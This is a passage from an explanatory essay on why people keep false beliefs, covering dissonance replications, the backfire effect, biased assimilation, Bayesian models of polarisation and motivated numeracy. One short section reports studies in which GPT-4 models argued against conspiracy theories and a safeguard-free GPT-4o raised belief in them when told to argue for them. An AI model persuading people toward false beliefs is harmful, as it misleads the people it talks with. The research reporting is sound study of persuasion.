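That smaller effect may still come from dissonance. Students who had argued against their own views reported feeling more uncomfortable and conflicted than the others. But among those who had argued freely, the most uncomfortable students ended up least favourable to the policy, the opposite of what we would expect if people changed their minds to relieve discomfort. The students may simply have persuaded themselves a little by thinking of arguments.

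Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones criticised the replication because the second group's score for freedom, 4.44, was near the middle of the scale. They argued that students who were merely told to write may have felt free enough to experience dissonance too. In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, another group of critics reanalysed the data and found that people who had argued for the policy moved towards it only if they said they had felt free.

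Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied for the replication team in *When Replication Fails*. They found nine earlier studies in which students who were merely told to write had felt even freer, and the researchers had still interpreted the results as support for the theory. They also noted that the reanalysis shows only a correlation. Students strongly opposed to higher fees might feel less free while arguing for them and also be less likely to change their minds.

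Their survey of the earlier research was more damaging. It covered 104 essay experiments going back to the 1960s, in which the average group contained about 17 people. An experiment needs about 86 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size usual in social psychology, and none of the 104 had that many. With groups so small, many experiments should have missed the effect even if it was real, so the long run of published successes suggests that researchers left many failures unpublished.

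Several critics defended the theory by changing auxiliary assumptions. They proposed that students had blamed their discomfort on the COVID-19 precautions, that the essays were too long, or that a short task beforehand had made the topic seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues replied that most of these explanations had little evidence, and that the theory already allows for so many ways of relieving discomfort that it risks becoming impossible to refute. By Lakatos's standard, the critics could still redeem these proposals. If essay length matters, for example, a large experiment with shorter essays should find the effect.

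Sleegers and colleagues tested only one kind of experiment and don't claim to have disproved cognitive dissonance. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* discusses the result alongside evidence from outside the laboratory, where military conscription did not make conscripts justify their service as the theory would predict, and harsher hazing did not make fraternity members feel closer to one another. The essay experiment also differs from a failed prophecy, because no prediction fails in it and the students lose nothing by admitting that they still dislike higher fees.

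### Do corrections backfire?

Most people who hold a false belief come across a fact that contradicts it, rather than seeing it fail on a particular day. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that such facts can make people believe the falsehood more strongly, which became known as the backfire effect.

In "When Corrections Fail" (2010), Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler asked American students to read invented news stories containing a misleading political claim. Some copies also included a correction. One story quoted President George W. Bush in a way that suggested Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion, and its correction described an official report that had found no stockpiles. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely to believe in the weapons than conservatives who did not. In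 a second experiment, 67% of conservatives who read a correction about tax cuts believed that the cuts had increased government revenue, compared with 36% of those who did not read it.

The effect was inconsistent even in the original paper. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq story with different wording, the correction no longer backfired among conservatives as a whole. The two experiments had only 130 and 197 participants, and conservatives were a minority of each. They also compared people who had read the correction with others who had not, so they didn't observe whether any individual's belief rose.

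Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). They ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people and tested corrections on 52 political issues, choosing divisive topics where a backfire seemed most likely. None of the corrections backfired. On average, people moved towards the facts, even when the facts were awkward for their own side.

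Nyhan and Reifler accepted the new evidence and joined Wood and Porter in a further study of Donald Trump's 2016 claims about rising crime. Trump's supporters who read a correction gave more accurate answers about crime but liked Trump no less. They gave up a particular claim and kept the view it was meant to support. A voter can have many reasons for supporting a candidate, and one wrong statistic need not outweigh the rest. In 2021 Nyhan concluded that false political beliefs last mainly because the effect of corrections fades and people hear the false claims again, rather than because corrections strengthen the beliefs.

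### Arguing with people who believe conspiracy theories

Believers in conspiracy theories are a harder test, because they can explain away contrary facts as part of the cover-up. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each person then exchanged three rounds of messages with the AI model GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers instructed the model to argue against most participants' theories by answering the evidence they had given, and to discuss something unrelated with the rest.

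The researchers measured each person's belief before and after the discussion, whereas *When Prophecy Fails* had no such measurements. Among people who discussed their theory, confidence fell by about 20% on average (from 80 to 64, for example), and it was still that much lower two months later. About a quarter of them ended below the middle of the scale, so they no longer leaned towards the theory. Most of the others still believed it, but less strongly.

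This result fits the view that people keep a theory because its auxiliary assumptions protect it. A general correction contradicts one claim without addressing the believer's other reasons, whereas the model replied to the reasons each person had given. In a follow-up study, the conversations stopped working when the same researchers told the model to persuade people without facts or evidence.

However, people's willingness to change their minds did not depend on whether the arguments were true. In experiments that Costello and colleagues reported in 2026, participants started out unsure about conspiracy theories. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised their belief when told to argue for the theories about as much as it lowered their belief when told to argue against them.

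The people in all these studies also typed their survey answers in private, without fellow believers watching, and probably few had risked as much on a conspiracy theory as Charles Laughead had on the flood. Festinger, Riecken and Schachter had expected belief to hold up best among people who had made sacrifices for it and had other believers around them. Nobody has yet measured the confidence of enough such people before and after a failure to establish whether this is true.

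## How can motivated reasoning be told apart from trust in what one already believes?

A person who rejects evidence against a theory may want the theory to be true, or may trust it more than the evidence. Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* gives an example. If a friend in Berkeley, California, says she saw a coyote walk past her house, most people will believe her, because coyotes live in the hills nearby. If she says she saw a polar bear, they will assume that she is mistaken, lying or hallucinating. They doubt the second report because of what they already believe about Berkeley, not because they want it to be false. They should still become very slightly less sure that Berkeley has no polar bears.

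In the 1970s, critics argued that prior beliefs could explain the results of every experiment that psychologists had offered as evidence of motivated reasoning. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda replied with a review of the research and an account of how a wish could affect reasoning.

### Accuracy goals and directional goals

Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer.

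People often think more carefully when they want to be accurate. In a simulated murder trial, people who expected to justify their verdict were less swayed by the order of the evidence. This was true only if they were told before reading that they would have to justify it, which suggests that the expectation changed how they read the evidence and not just how cautiously they answered.

In Kunda's account, directional goals affect which memories and rules of reasoning come to mind. Students who want to believe they will do well may recall more of their successes than their failures. They feel objective because they don't notice that their search was one-sided, or that a different wish would have led them to reasons for the opposite conclusion.

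People must still find reasons they think would persuade an impartial observer. Kunda writes that they come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". Thomas Gilovich's study of sports fans shows this limit. When he drew attention to a fluke that might have decided a match, the losing team's fans became more confident that their team would win a rematch. Without a fluke to blame, they lost faith in the team. The fluke served as an auxiliary assumption that protected their belief. But Kunda acknowledged that the fans of the two teams may have started with different beliefs about their teams, so the study does not prove a motive.

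Some of Kunda's evidence has weakened since 1990. She thought research on cognitive dissonance provided the most extensive support for directional goals, and most of that research used the induced-compliance method. A large 2024 replication did not find that method's main effect.

### The capital punishment experiment

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the best-known experiment on how people judge evidence against their beliefs. As Guess and Coppock (2020) describe it, the researchers surveyed 151 Stanford students and chose 24 strong supporters and 24 strong opponents of capital punishment. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that capital punishment deters murder and one finding that it does not. One study compared states and the other followed murder rates over time, and the researchers varied which method went with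 which result.

For each study, the students first read only the result and reported how much their opinions had changed. They then read a description of the method and some criticisms of it, rated the study, wrote down their reasons and again reported any change in their opinions.

| Average on a scale from −8 to 8 | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
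| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing the study that found deterrence was | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing the study that found none was | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported change in support for capital punishment | 1.5 | −1.7 |

Each side rated the study that agreed with it more highly, which psychologists call biased assimilation. Each side also reported ending up further from the other, which they call polarisation.

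Students who supported capital punishment reported moving 0.7 points against it after reading only that a study had found no deterrence. After reading the details and criticisms of the same study, they reported moving 0.7 points in favour. Kunda took this pattern as a sign that people accept unwelcome evidence when they cannot refute it. But the researchers had supplied the criticisms, so the experiment could not show whether the students would have thought of any themselves.

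The evidence for polarisation is much weaker than the evidence for biased assimilation. Lord and colleagues asked students how far their opinions had moved, instead of comparing their opinions before and after. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found substantial biased assimilation, and polarisation in the changes people reported. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared opinions before and after has found that the two sides moved apart. Some individuals may still polarise. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* that genuine polarisation occurs, but infrequently.

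Guess and Coppock repeated the 1979 experiment's procedure with 118 people and got very similar ratings and the same kind of self-reported polarisation. They also ran a larger experiment that randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for or against deterrence, which the 1979 experiment had not done. Supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they received.

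### Different ratings without a motive

Biased assimilation looks like motivated reasoning, but people who only want the truth can also show it. Suppose a study has a 0.7 chance of being reliable. A reliable study reports the truth about a theory T, and an unreliable one is no better than a coin flip. The study reports that T is false.

If T is true, only an unreliable study that happened to reach the wrong answer could produce this report, with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If T is false, a reliable study would produce it, and an unreliable one would do so half the time, for a total probability of 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85. The report multiplies anyone's odds on T by 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. The study's reliability is an auxiliary assumption here, so people divide the blame between it and T, much as in Strevens's formula.

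| | Believer | Doubter |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of T before the report | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Probability of T after the report | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Probability that the study is reliable, before | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Probability that the study is reliable, after | 0.32 | 0.81 |

The believer now thinks the study is probably unreliable, and the doubter trusts it more than before. Neither wants T to be true or false, and they agreed about the study until they learned its result. But both have become less confident in T, so different ratings of a study do not imply that people's beliefs are moving apart.

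The students in 1979 read two studies with opposite results. If a second study of the same kind reports that T is true, the two reports cancel out and the believer returns to 0.90 confidence in T. The believer gives the favourable study a 0.74 chance of being reliable and the unfavourable one a 0.08 chance. The doubter returns to 0.10 and reverses these ratings. Both therefore show strong biased assimilation, though each ends as confident in T as at the start.

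This defence does not cover everything the students did. According to Kunda, they criticised the unwelcome study for faults such as too small a sample or a poor choice of cases. A surprising result is a good reason to suspect a hidden mistake, but it does not change the size of the sample. A student who finds the sample too small only when the result is unwelcome is not reasoning like the believer in the example. Even then, the cause need not be a wish, since someone convinced that a study is wrong may look harder for faults and seize on the first one they find.

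### When should the same evidence drive people apart?

The believer and the doubter changed their confidence in T in the same direction because they agreed about which result was more likely if T was true. People who disagree about this can change their confidence in opposite directions. CAS LMU's *Polarization and disagreement* describes two people, Alice and Bob, who examine a handwriting sample from a crime. Alice thinks it looks like suspect A's and Bob thinks it looks like suspect B's, so the same sample makes Alice more confident that A is guilty and Bob less confident.

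Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, showed that people's beliefs can also diverge when those people largely agree about how the evidence arises. They used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how facts make one another more or less likely, to work out when two people should both become surer of opposite views, both become less sure, or move in the same direction. In an experiment, people's beliefs tended to change in the directions these networks predicted.

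One explanation of the capital punishment result, as the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2018) describes it in *Troubles with Bayesianism*, assumes that people think researchers tend to confirm their own beliefs. It also assumes that people think most others disagree with them about capital punishment.

Suppose, for example, that two studies have a 0.5 chance of contradicting each other if most researchers are wrong about whether capital punishment deters crime, because the facts and the researchers' opinions push the results in opposite directions. If most researchers are right, the chance is only 0.1. A supporter gives deterrence a probability of 0.8 and thinks there is a 0.8 chance that most researchers reject it. For the supporter, contradictory studies have a probability of 0.42 if capital punishment deters crime and 0.18 if it does not, so reading them raises the supporter's probability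 of deterrence from 0.80 to 0.90. For an opponent with the opposite opinions, who thinks most researchers accept deterrence, the probability falls from 0.20 to 0.10.

Mandelbaum finds these assumptions implausible. Jern and colleagues gave no evidence that people make them, and people usually overestimate how many others agree with them. The networks also could not explain a study of beliefs about the assassination of President Kennedy, in which only the views of people with strong opinions moved apart.

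The philosopher Kevin Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that a standard Bayesian can't expect in advance to become more confident, because the possible changes in belief balance out. The supporter in the made-up case would become less sure, on average, if the studies agreed with each other. Standard Bayesian models can therefore explain why people's opinions diverge after a particular surprise, but not why they would diverge predictably. Dorst thinks even predictable polarisation can be rational, but his argument requires giving up some standard Bayesian assumptions.

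Another explanation is that people examine some evidence more carefully than other evidence. The philosopher Thomas Kelly (not the Thomas Kelly who studied Dorothy Martin's group) argued in 2008 that people can do this, reach different conclusions from one another and still be rational. As Mandelbaum summarises his argument, how much time to spend on a piece of evidence is a practical question, and someone with well-founded beliefs has no special duty to spend it on contrary evidence.

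Kelly's argument is convincing about how people spend their time, but less so about what they conclude afterwards. A reader who spends an hour on an unwelcome study and finds three faults is right to trust it less. But if the same reader spends five minutes on a welcome study and finds no faults, that is only weak evidence that it has none. A reader who remembers searching one study harder than the other should allow for the difference.

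### A psychological immune system

Mandelbaum thinks arguments about biased assimilation end in a stalemate, because a Bayesian can usually find some set of assumptions that fits the behavior. He finds it more telling when people accept evidence against a belief and then hold the belief more firmly.

His main example is a 1975 experiment by Daniel Batson. Participants read an invented article about newly discovered letters in which New Testament writers admitted that Jesus was not the Son of God. Christians who accepted the article as true reported believing in Jesus's divinity more strongly than before, while those who dismissed it did not change their belief.

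Mandelbaum explains this with a "psychological immune system", which builds on Festinger's theory of dissonance. When evidence threatens a belief that is central to someone's sense of self, they may strengthen that belief to relieve the discomfort. People defend less important beliefs less vigorously, but may keep them because changing them takes effort. In other experiments, people who had just formed an opinion about whether good firefighters take more risks kept it after seeing data that contradicted it.

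Mandelbaum also cites August Petermann, a nineteenth-century German geographer who believed the sea around the North Pole was free of ice. After a British expedition that set out in 1875 found solid ice, Petermann lobbied for another voyage, and the American ship *Jeannette* was lost on it. Mandelbaum says Petermann's confidence had increased, but the lobbying shows only that Petermann still believed his theory, or at least wanted others to. Mandelbaum's use of *When Prophecy Fails* has the same problem.

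Haydar (2025) replies in *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?* that people often do change beliefs they care about. In a study of the 2016 American election, Facebook users who saw political information that went against their views became less polarised. In other research, people with strong party loyalties gave more moderate answers to political questions when offered small payments for correct answers. Some of the extreme beliefs reported in surveys may therefore be displays of loyalty. Haydar also notes that only twelve Christians in Batson's study accepted the article, all from one youth programme for girls in New Jersey, and that no meaningful replication followed.

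Haydar also offers a Bayesian explanation for cases where belief really grows. People can't consider everything they know each time they revise a belief, so they draw on a sample of the evidence. The sample tends to include evidence that has been useful before, which for an old belief is mostly evidence in its favour. Someone may therefore say an article is true even though it has little effect on the sample.

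This explanation rescues the view that people revise their beliefs in a Bayesian way by changing an assumption about which evidence they use. The change is not obviously ad hoc, since similar sampling models describe other quick judgements well, and it could be tested by measuring how long new evidence takes to become as easy to draw on as old evidence. But it is better at explaining why beliefs persist than why they grow stronger. To become more confident without new support, a person would have to count some of the old evidence twice, which Bayes's theorem does not allow.

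Haydar and Kunda agree that people draw on a one-sided selection of what they know. Haydar attributes the selection to past use, and Kunda attributes it to what people want. An experiment can distinguish these explanations by changing what people want while keeping their past experience the same.

### Separating wishes from prior beliefs

A 1989 trivia experiment by William Klein and Kunda separated motivated reasoning from trust in existing beliefs. Students watched a man answer history questions perfectly and expected to play either with him or against him. Prospective partners rated him as better at history than prospective opponents did. The opponents still thought he was better than average, but they believed more strongly than the partners did that luck mattered in the game, and they rated the average student as better at it. Because the researchers had assigned the roles, the two groups'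 earlier beliefs are unlikely to explain the difference.

A similar experiment showed that wishes can affect memory. Researchers led people to think of introversion as desirable, and those people were then quicker to recall times when they had behaved like introverts. These experiments are good evidence that motivated reasoning exists, but the participants had acquired the wish only minutes earlier, so the results do not show how much of a scientist's or a believer's resistance comes from wanting to be right.

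Researchers can't assign someone a lifelong belief, so they have tried to measure wishes and beliefs separately. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes a recent attempt by Celniker and Ditto. Participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then judged the methods of an invented study of the policy. Some knew the study's result and others did not. Both their wishes and their prior beliefs contributed to bias in their judgements. But a person may believe a policy works because they support it, or support it because they believe it works, so separate measurements do not fully disentangle the two.

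Hutmacher and colleagues consider telling motivated reasoning apart from trust in prior beliefs one of three basic problems that remain open after decades of research. Another is what triggers motivated reasoning. A coffee drinker who doubts a report that coffee is harmful may want to keep enjoying coffee, or may see drinking it as part of who they are. Threats to identity seem to matter most, but some studies have found similar biases in simple learning tasks that have nothing to do with identity. Researchers also dispute whether people with greater reasoning ability are less prone to motivated reasoning.

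It is also unclear how a wish produces a biased judgement. People may apply different standards to welcome and unwelcome evidence, or apply the same standards but examine unwelcome evidence for longer. Memory is particularly hard to interpret. Someone who wants to keep a belief might forget a contrary fact or remember it well in order to argue against it, so researchers could count either result as evidence of motivated reasoning.

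Even a complete account of these processes would not settle when a bias is irrational. On a Bayesian view, people may use what they already know to judge a new study, as the believer and the doubter did. On another view, they should judge a study's methods without regard to its result. Experiments can show which of these standards people follow, but not which they should follow. Hutmacher and colleagues add that the bias may be a problem for society even if each person is reasonable, since people who interpret the same evidence differently will find it harder to settle their disagreements.

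## Are cleverer people better at defending wrong beliefs?

Someone who reasons well could use that skill to find the weak point in a favourite theory or to think of excuses for it. In the 1980s the psychologist David Perkins asked people about public questions, such as whether more money for schools would improve teaching, and had them list every argument they could think of on either side. People with higher IQs gave more arguments for the answer they favoured, but no more for the opposite answer. *Learning to reason* (Perkins, 2019) reports twelve experiments on getting students to argue better about such questions, including courses in critical thinking and prompts to develop their arguments.

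Perkins's IQ result shows that people with higher IQs can produce more arguments for their own side. It doesn't show that their beliefs are less accurate or harder to change. Someone who gives six reasons for a view and one against it may still be willing to give it up, and people with higher IQs may tend to choose the better-supported answer in the first place.

My-side bias is the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own side. In an example from Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, about 51% of people thought Germany should ban an American car with a poor safety record, but significantly more thought the United States should ban a German car with the same record. The psychologist Keith Stanovich and his colleagues reviewed many such experiments in 2013 and concluded that the size of a person's my-side bias has very little to do with their intelligence. If so,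 cleverness neither protects people from the bias nor makes it worse.

### Knowledge as ammunition

The idea that cleverness makes people more biased towards their own beliefs owes much to a 2006 paper by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge. They gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action and told them to be even-handed. The students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger, and they spent more time on opposing arguments, mostly to argue against them. Students who knew more about politics did this more. Taber and Lodge called this the sophistication effect and suggested that knowledgeable people are better equipped to counter arguments they dislike.

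However, they measured political knowledge, not intelligence. A knowledgeable student may also reject an argument because they have heard it before and know a good reply, so this finding has the same ambiguity as other evidence of motivated reasoning.

In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, applied the idea to learning about bias. He once told his mother that experts who say they are 99% sure are right only about 70% of the time. He quickly added that she should apply this to herself too, but she was already looking forward to using it on other people. An acquaintance who learned that experts are overconfident stopped trusting their forecasts and confidently made a dubious one of his own. When Yudkowsky told someone that clever people can argue themselves into error, the man used this to dismiss the next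 thing Yudkowsky said that he disliked, without pointing to any flaw in it. Yudkowsky calls such a reply a "Fully General Counterargument" because it works equally well against any claim, much like a conspiracy theorist's excuse that the press always lies.

These are anecdotes, and the only research Yudkowsky cites to show that learning about biases can do harm is Taber and Lodge's. To test his warning, someone would have to teach a random half of a group about biases and then compare how fairly the two halves judge arguments.

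There is better evidence that people notice bias more easily in others than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich described several well-known thinking errors to participants and asked how prone they and other people were to each. Participants generally rated others as more prone, and the gap was just as large, if anything slightly larger, among those with greater cognitive ability. This would be justified if more able people made fewer of these errors, but college entrance exam scores are unrelated to many of them. People without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors, so admitting that one is probably biased doesn't remove the bias.

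### The skin cream and the gun ban

The most famous evidence that ability makes bias worse comes from a 2013 experiment by the law professor Dan Kahan and three psychologists, published as *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017). They gave 1,111 American adults nine word problems to test their numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. Each person then read about one invented study.

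In one version, researchers had given a new skin cream to some patients with a rash and not to others, then counted how many in each group got better or worse. Participants saw the four counts, without the percentages in the last column below, and had to say whether patients who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than those who didn't.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
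|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 223/298 = 74.8% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 107/128 = 83.6% |

The data suggest that the cream made rashes worse, because a smaller share of users than non-users got better. The cream can appear to work because almost three times as many users got better as got worse, and more than twice as many users as non-users got better. But most non-users got better too, and there were only 128 of them compared with 298 users, so a fair comparison uses the share of each group that improved.

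Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts, comparing 223 with 75 or 223 with 107, would give the wrong answer. For some participants they swapped the column headings, which reversed the correct answer. Other participants saw the same four numbers in a study of cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with columns for cities where crime fell and cities where it rose. The researchers swapped these headings for some participants too, so the data supported the ban in one version and counted against it in the other.

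Across all versions, 59% of participants got the answer wrong. With the skin cream, numeracy helped, and three-quarters of those with seven or more of the nine numeracy problems right read the table correctly. Politics made no real difference. With the gun ban, numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited the person's politics. The researchers estimated how much more likely someone with seven numeracy problems right was to read the gun data correctly than someone with three right:

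| Advantage of the more numerate person, in percentage points | Conservative Republicans | Liberal Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer suited their side | 21 (± 16) | 32 (± 20) |
| The right answer went against their side | 3 (± 16) | 11 (± 20) |

Less numerate people were 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data favoured their side than when the data contradicted it. Among more numerate people the gap was 45 points. Kahan and his colleagues called this pattern motivated numeracy. They proposed that numerate people, like everyone else, first see the easy, wrong answer. They accept it if it suits their side, but otherwise they work out the proportions and find that the data support their side after all. Less numerate people may want a different answer just as much but can't find it.

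Kahan and colleagues think this behaviour makes sense for the individual. One citizen's opinion about handguns has almost no effect on crime, but it can damage their relationships if it offends friends and colleagues. They argue that people therefore gain more from agreeing with their group than from being right, and that able people are better at keeping their views in line with the group's.

The experiment's 20-point difference between the gaps had a margin of error of 16 points either way, so the true figure could have been very small. The researchers also recorded people's party and ideology but not their opinions about gun bans. A Republican who got the data wrong may have been protecting an identity, or may have trusted an existing belief that bans don't work. Some participants may also have answered based on what they thought gun bans really do, rather than what the table showed.

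### Did the result hold up?

Kahan and Peters repeated the experiment with 1,596 people and got the same result. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, list that study and three successful replications by other teams, including an Australian one about climate change. In their own experiment, 746 people, most of them British, read a table of data on a strict immigration policy. Politics again affected how well people read the table, but this effect was no larger among the more numerate.

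Ballarini and Sloman reported in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017) that they had "failed to replicate" the finding, but they had tested only 55 people, few of them conservative. *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, includes the emails that followed. Kahan objected that so small and different a study could not count as a failed replication. Ballarini agreed that they should have used another word. Sloman stood by the report because, he said, each person had done more tasks and the results were systematic. Gelman thought the data were probably too noisy to show much. A reader of the post added a textbook example of two studies, one of 60 people and one of 20, that find effects of almost the same size, though only the larger study's result is statistically significant. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on Kahan's site,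 used the case to show how replication can go wrong.

Kahan and Peters argued more generally that the effect would appear only in large samples that represented ordinary Americans. This was a respectable rescue by Lakatos's standard, because they blamed the failures on the auxiliary assumption that the samples were good enough, and their argument implied that a better sample would show the effect.

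Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested that implication on 2,355 Americans. The participants came from a panel that recruits people at random to match the population, and a member of Kahan's original team agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. The researchers also published their plan in advance. Each participant read a study about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes, with the same four numbers as in the 2013 study.

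People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their side, which showed political bias. More numerate people were also more accurate. If motivated numeracy were at work, numeracy would have helped more when the right answer was welcome, but it did not. A one-unit rise in the numeracy score added 11.1 percentage points of accuracy when the answer was welcome and 11.0 when it was unwelcome. The estimated interaction, which measures this difference, was 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points.

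On gun control, Kahan's original topic, the pattern leaned the other way. Political fit made a difference of about 19 points among less numerate people and 2 points among more numerate people. Only about 470 people saw that topic, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that numeracy reduces bias. The taxation results came closest to the original pattern but were not significant either.

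Persson and colleagues' Swedish-led team had already run a planned replication with about 3,000 people in 2021. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, report that it found no general interaction between ideology and numeracy. Stagnaro and colleagues class its results as mixed, and in total they count one independent success (the Australian one), six failures and three mixed results. Connor lists more successes, so the tally depends partly on who compiles it. Some of the failures are also weak evidence about numeracy. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, found no difference between Democrats and Republicans on any pandemic topic, so there was no political bias for numeracy to amplify.

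The strongest recent support for the original idea comes from Yu and Opfer themselves. Among 1,000 American adults, they found no motivated numeracy based on political identity. They then looked instead at the opinion each person had given beforehand about whether gun bans or the new cream would help. More numerate people did better when the data agreed with that opinion, but not when the data contradicted it. This happened even with the skin cream, which nobody has a political reason to defend.

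An analysis by Yu and Opfer suggests that numeracy helps people protect whatever they already think, but they had not planned the analysis, and some of its results are odd. For example, more numerate people did worse than less numerate people when the right answer was that the rash or crime had decreased. Stagnaro and colleagues also recorded prior beliefs, in a larger and more representative sample. People were 6 points more accurate when the answer matched their prior belief and 8 points more accurate when it suited their political side, and neither gap varied with numeracy.

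Making the table easier to read can reduce ideological bias. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, showed British participants data on whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had increased support for extremism. At first, people read the table more accurately when the answer fitted their ideology. Explaining the calculation reduced this bias only slightly, but adding the percentages reduced it substantially. This fits the view that people fall back on their beliefs when the numbers are too much work. It is harder to explain if people use arithmetic mainly to reach the answer they want, because then doing the arithmetic for them should not make them fairer.

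### Comparing people with Bayes's theorem

Reading a table correctly is different from changing one's mind. In a 1987 study by Kunda, women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical than others of research linking coffee to a disease, yet they became considerably more worried about getting the disease.

In *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand therefore measured people's beliefs before and after new evidence. About 500 Americans rated how likely 16 political statements were to be true. Half the statements would favour Democrats if true, and half would favour Republicans. After each rating, participants saw a message, "TRUE" or "FALSE", which they knew was right two times out of three. They later rated the statements again.

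Because the messages had a known accuracy, the researchers could calculate what each person should have believed. Someone who gave a statement a probability of 60% and then saw "TRUE" should have moved to

(0.6 × 2/3) / (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3) = 0.75.

If that person answered 80%, they had gone 5 points too far.

Participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

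People who did better on the test ended up closer to the Bayesian answer. They changed their beliefs by close to the correct amount after both welcome and unwelcome messages, whereas low scorers changed theirs too little after welcome messages and too much after unwelcome ones. Without the Bayesian comparison, the researchers might have mistaken the high scorers' larger response to welcome messages and smaller response to unwelcome ones for greater bias.

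This experiment is a limited test of the sophistication effect because a message containing only "TRUE" or "FALSE" gives a clever person nothing to argue with. Taber and Lodge's students read full arguments, which they could argue against.

In *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 504 people in the United Kingdom to judge news messages, a task closer to everyday reading, and collected 4,963 ratings. People favoured news that suited their views, on both political and non-political topics. Cognitive reflection probably had only a small link with this bias, and on political topics it was more likely to go with less bias than with more. The researchers could not tell whether inhibitory control, the ability to suppress a first response, made any difference. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024), more numerate people made smaller errors overall in judging climate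 data, but their errors were just as biased towards their own attitudes as other people's were.

### Ability, knowledge and open-mindedness

Writers who warn about clever people often fail to distinguish ability, knowledge and thinking style. Ability is how well someone can reason when they try. Knowledge is what they have learned about a subject. Thinking style is what they tend to do unprompted, such as looking for evidence against their own view. A brilliant mathematician may know nothing about gun laws, and someone who follows politics closely may be unwilling to consider opposing arguments.

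The Cognitive Reflection Test measures both ability and the habit of checking a first answer, so its scores can't separate the two. Kahan and colleagues included its three questions in their numeracy test, so their measure of numeracy partly reflected that habit.

The evidence that a trait makes partisans more one-sided is strongest for knowledge, which is what Taber and Lodge measured. *From political to democratic sophistication* (2025), a review of later research, also describes politically sophisticated people as especially prone to motivated reasoning. *Cognitive ability, but not cognitive reflection, predicts expressing greater political animosity* (2024) reports that people with greater cognitive ability expressed more hostility towards political opponents, but more reflective people did not. Its authors suggest that able people know more about politics and so see more clearly which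 groups oppose them, though they did not test this explanation.

Researchers have had trouble showing that open-mindedness helps, though it should almost by definition. They usually measure it with questionnaires, and a stubborn person may sincerely describe themselves as open to argument. In the 2012 study of the bias blind spot, people who scored as more open-minded had as large a blind spot as anyone else. The 2025 review on political sophistication lists scientific curiosity, mixed feelings about an issue and the wish to be a good citizen among the things that may counteract bias. Kahan and colleagues accept that some habits of mind may protect people from motivated reasoning, but they think these habits are rare and distinct from numeracy or scientific knowledge.

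### Why able partisans disagree more in surveys

Surveys have repeatedly found that the most educated or reflective partisans are the furthest apart in their views. *Pro‐Science Beliefs* (2025) summarises this research on climate change, stem cells, the Big Bang and evolution. More reflective liberals are more worried about climate change than less reflective ones, while more reflective conservatives are less worried than less reflective ones. Tappin and colleagues list similar findings for vaccination, fracking and Iraq's supposed weapons. These gaps are real and are the main reason the sophistication effect seems plausible.

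More able people can end up further apart than others even if bias doesn't grow with ability. Suppose two people both start at 50% on some claim, and each reads a newspaper that they have good reason to trust. Each article in one paper multiplies its reader's odds on the claim by 1.5, and each article in the other divides them by 1.5. After two articles each, the readers are at 69% and 31%, and after ten they are at 98% and 2%. If able people read more, or take in more of what they read, they will be further apart than others, even though everyone updates their beliefs by the same rule. In that case the problem is their sources, and the sensible remedy is to change them.

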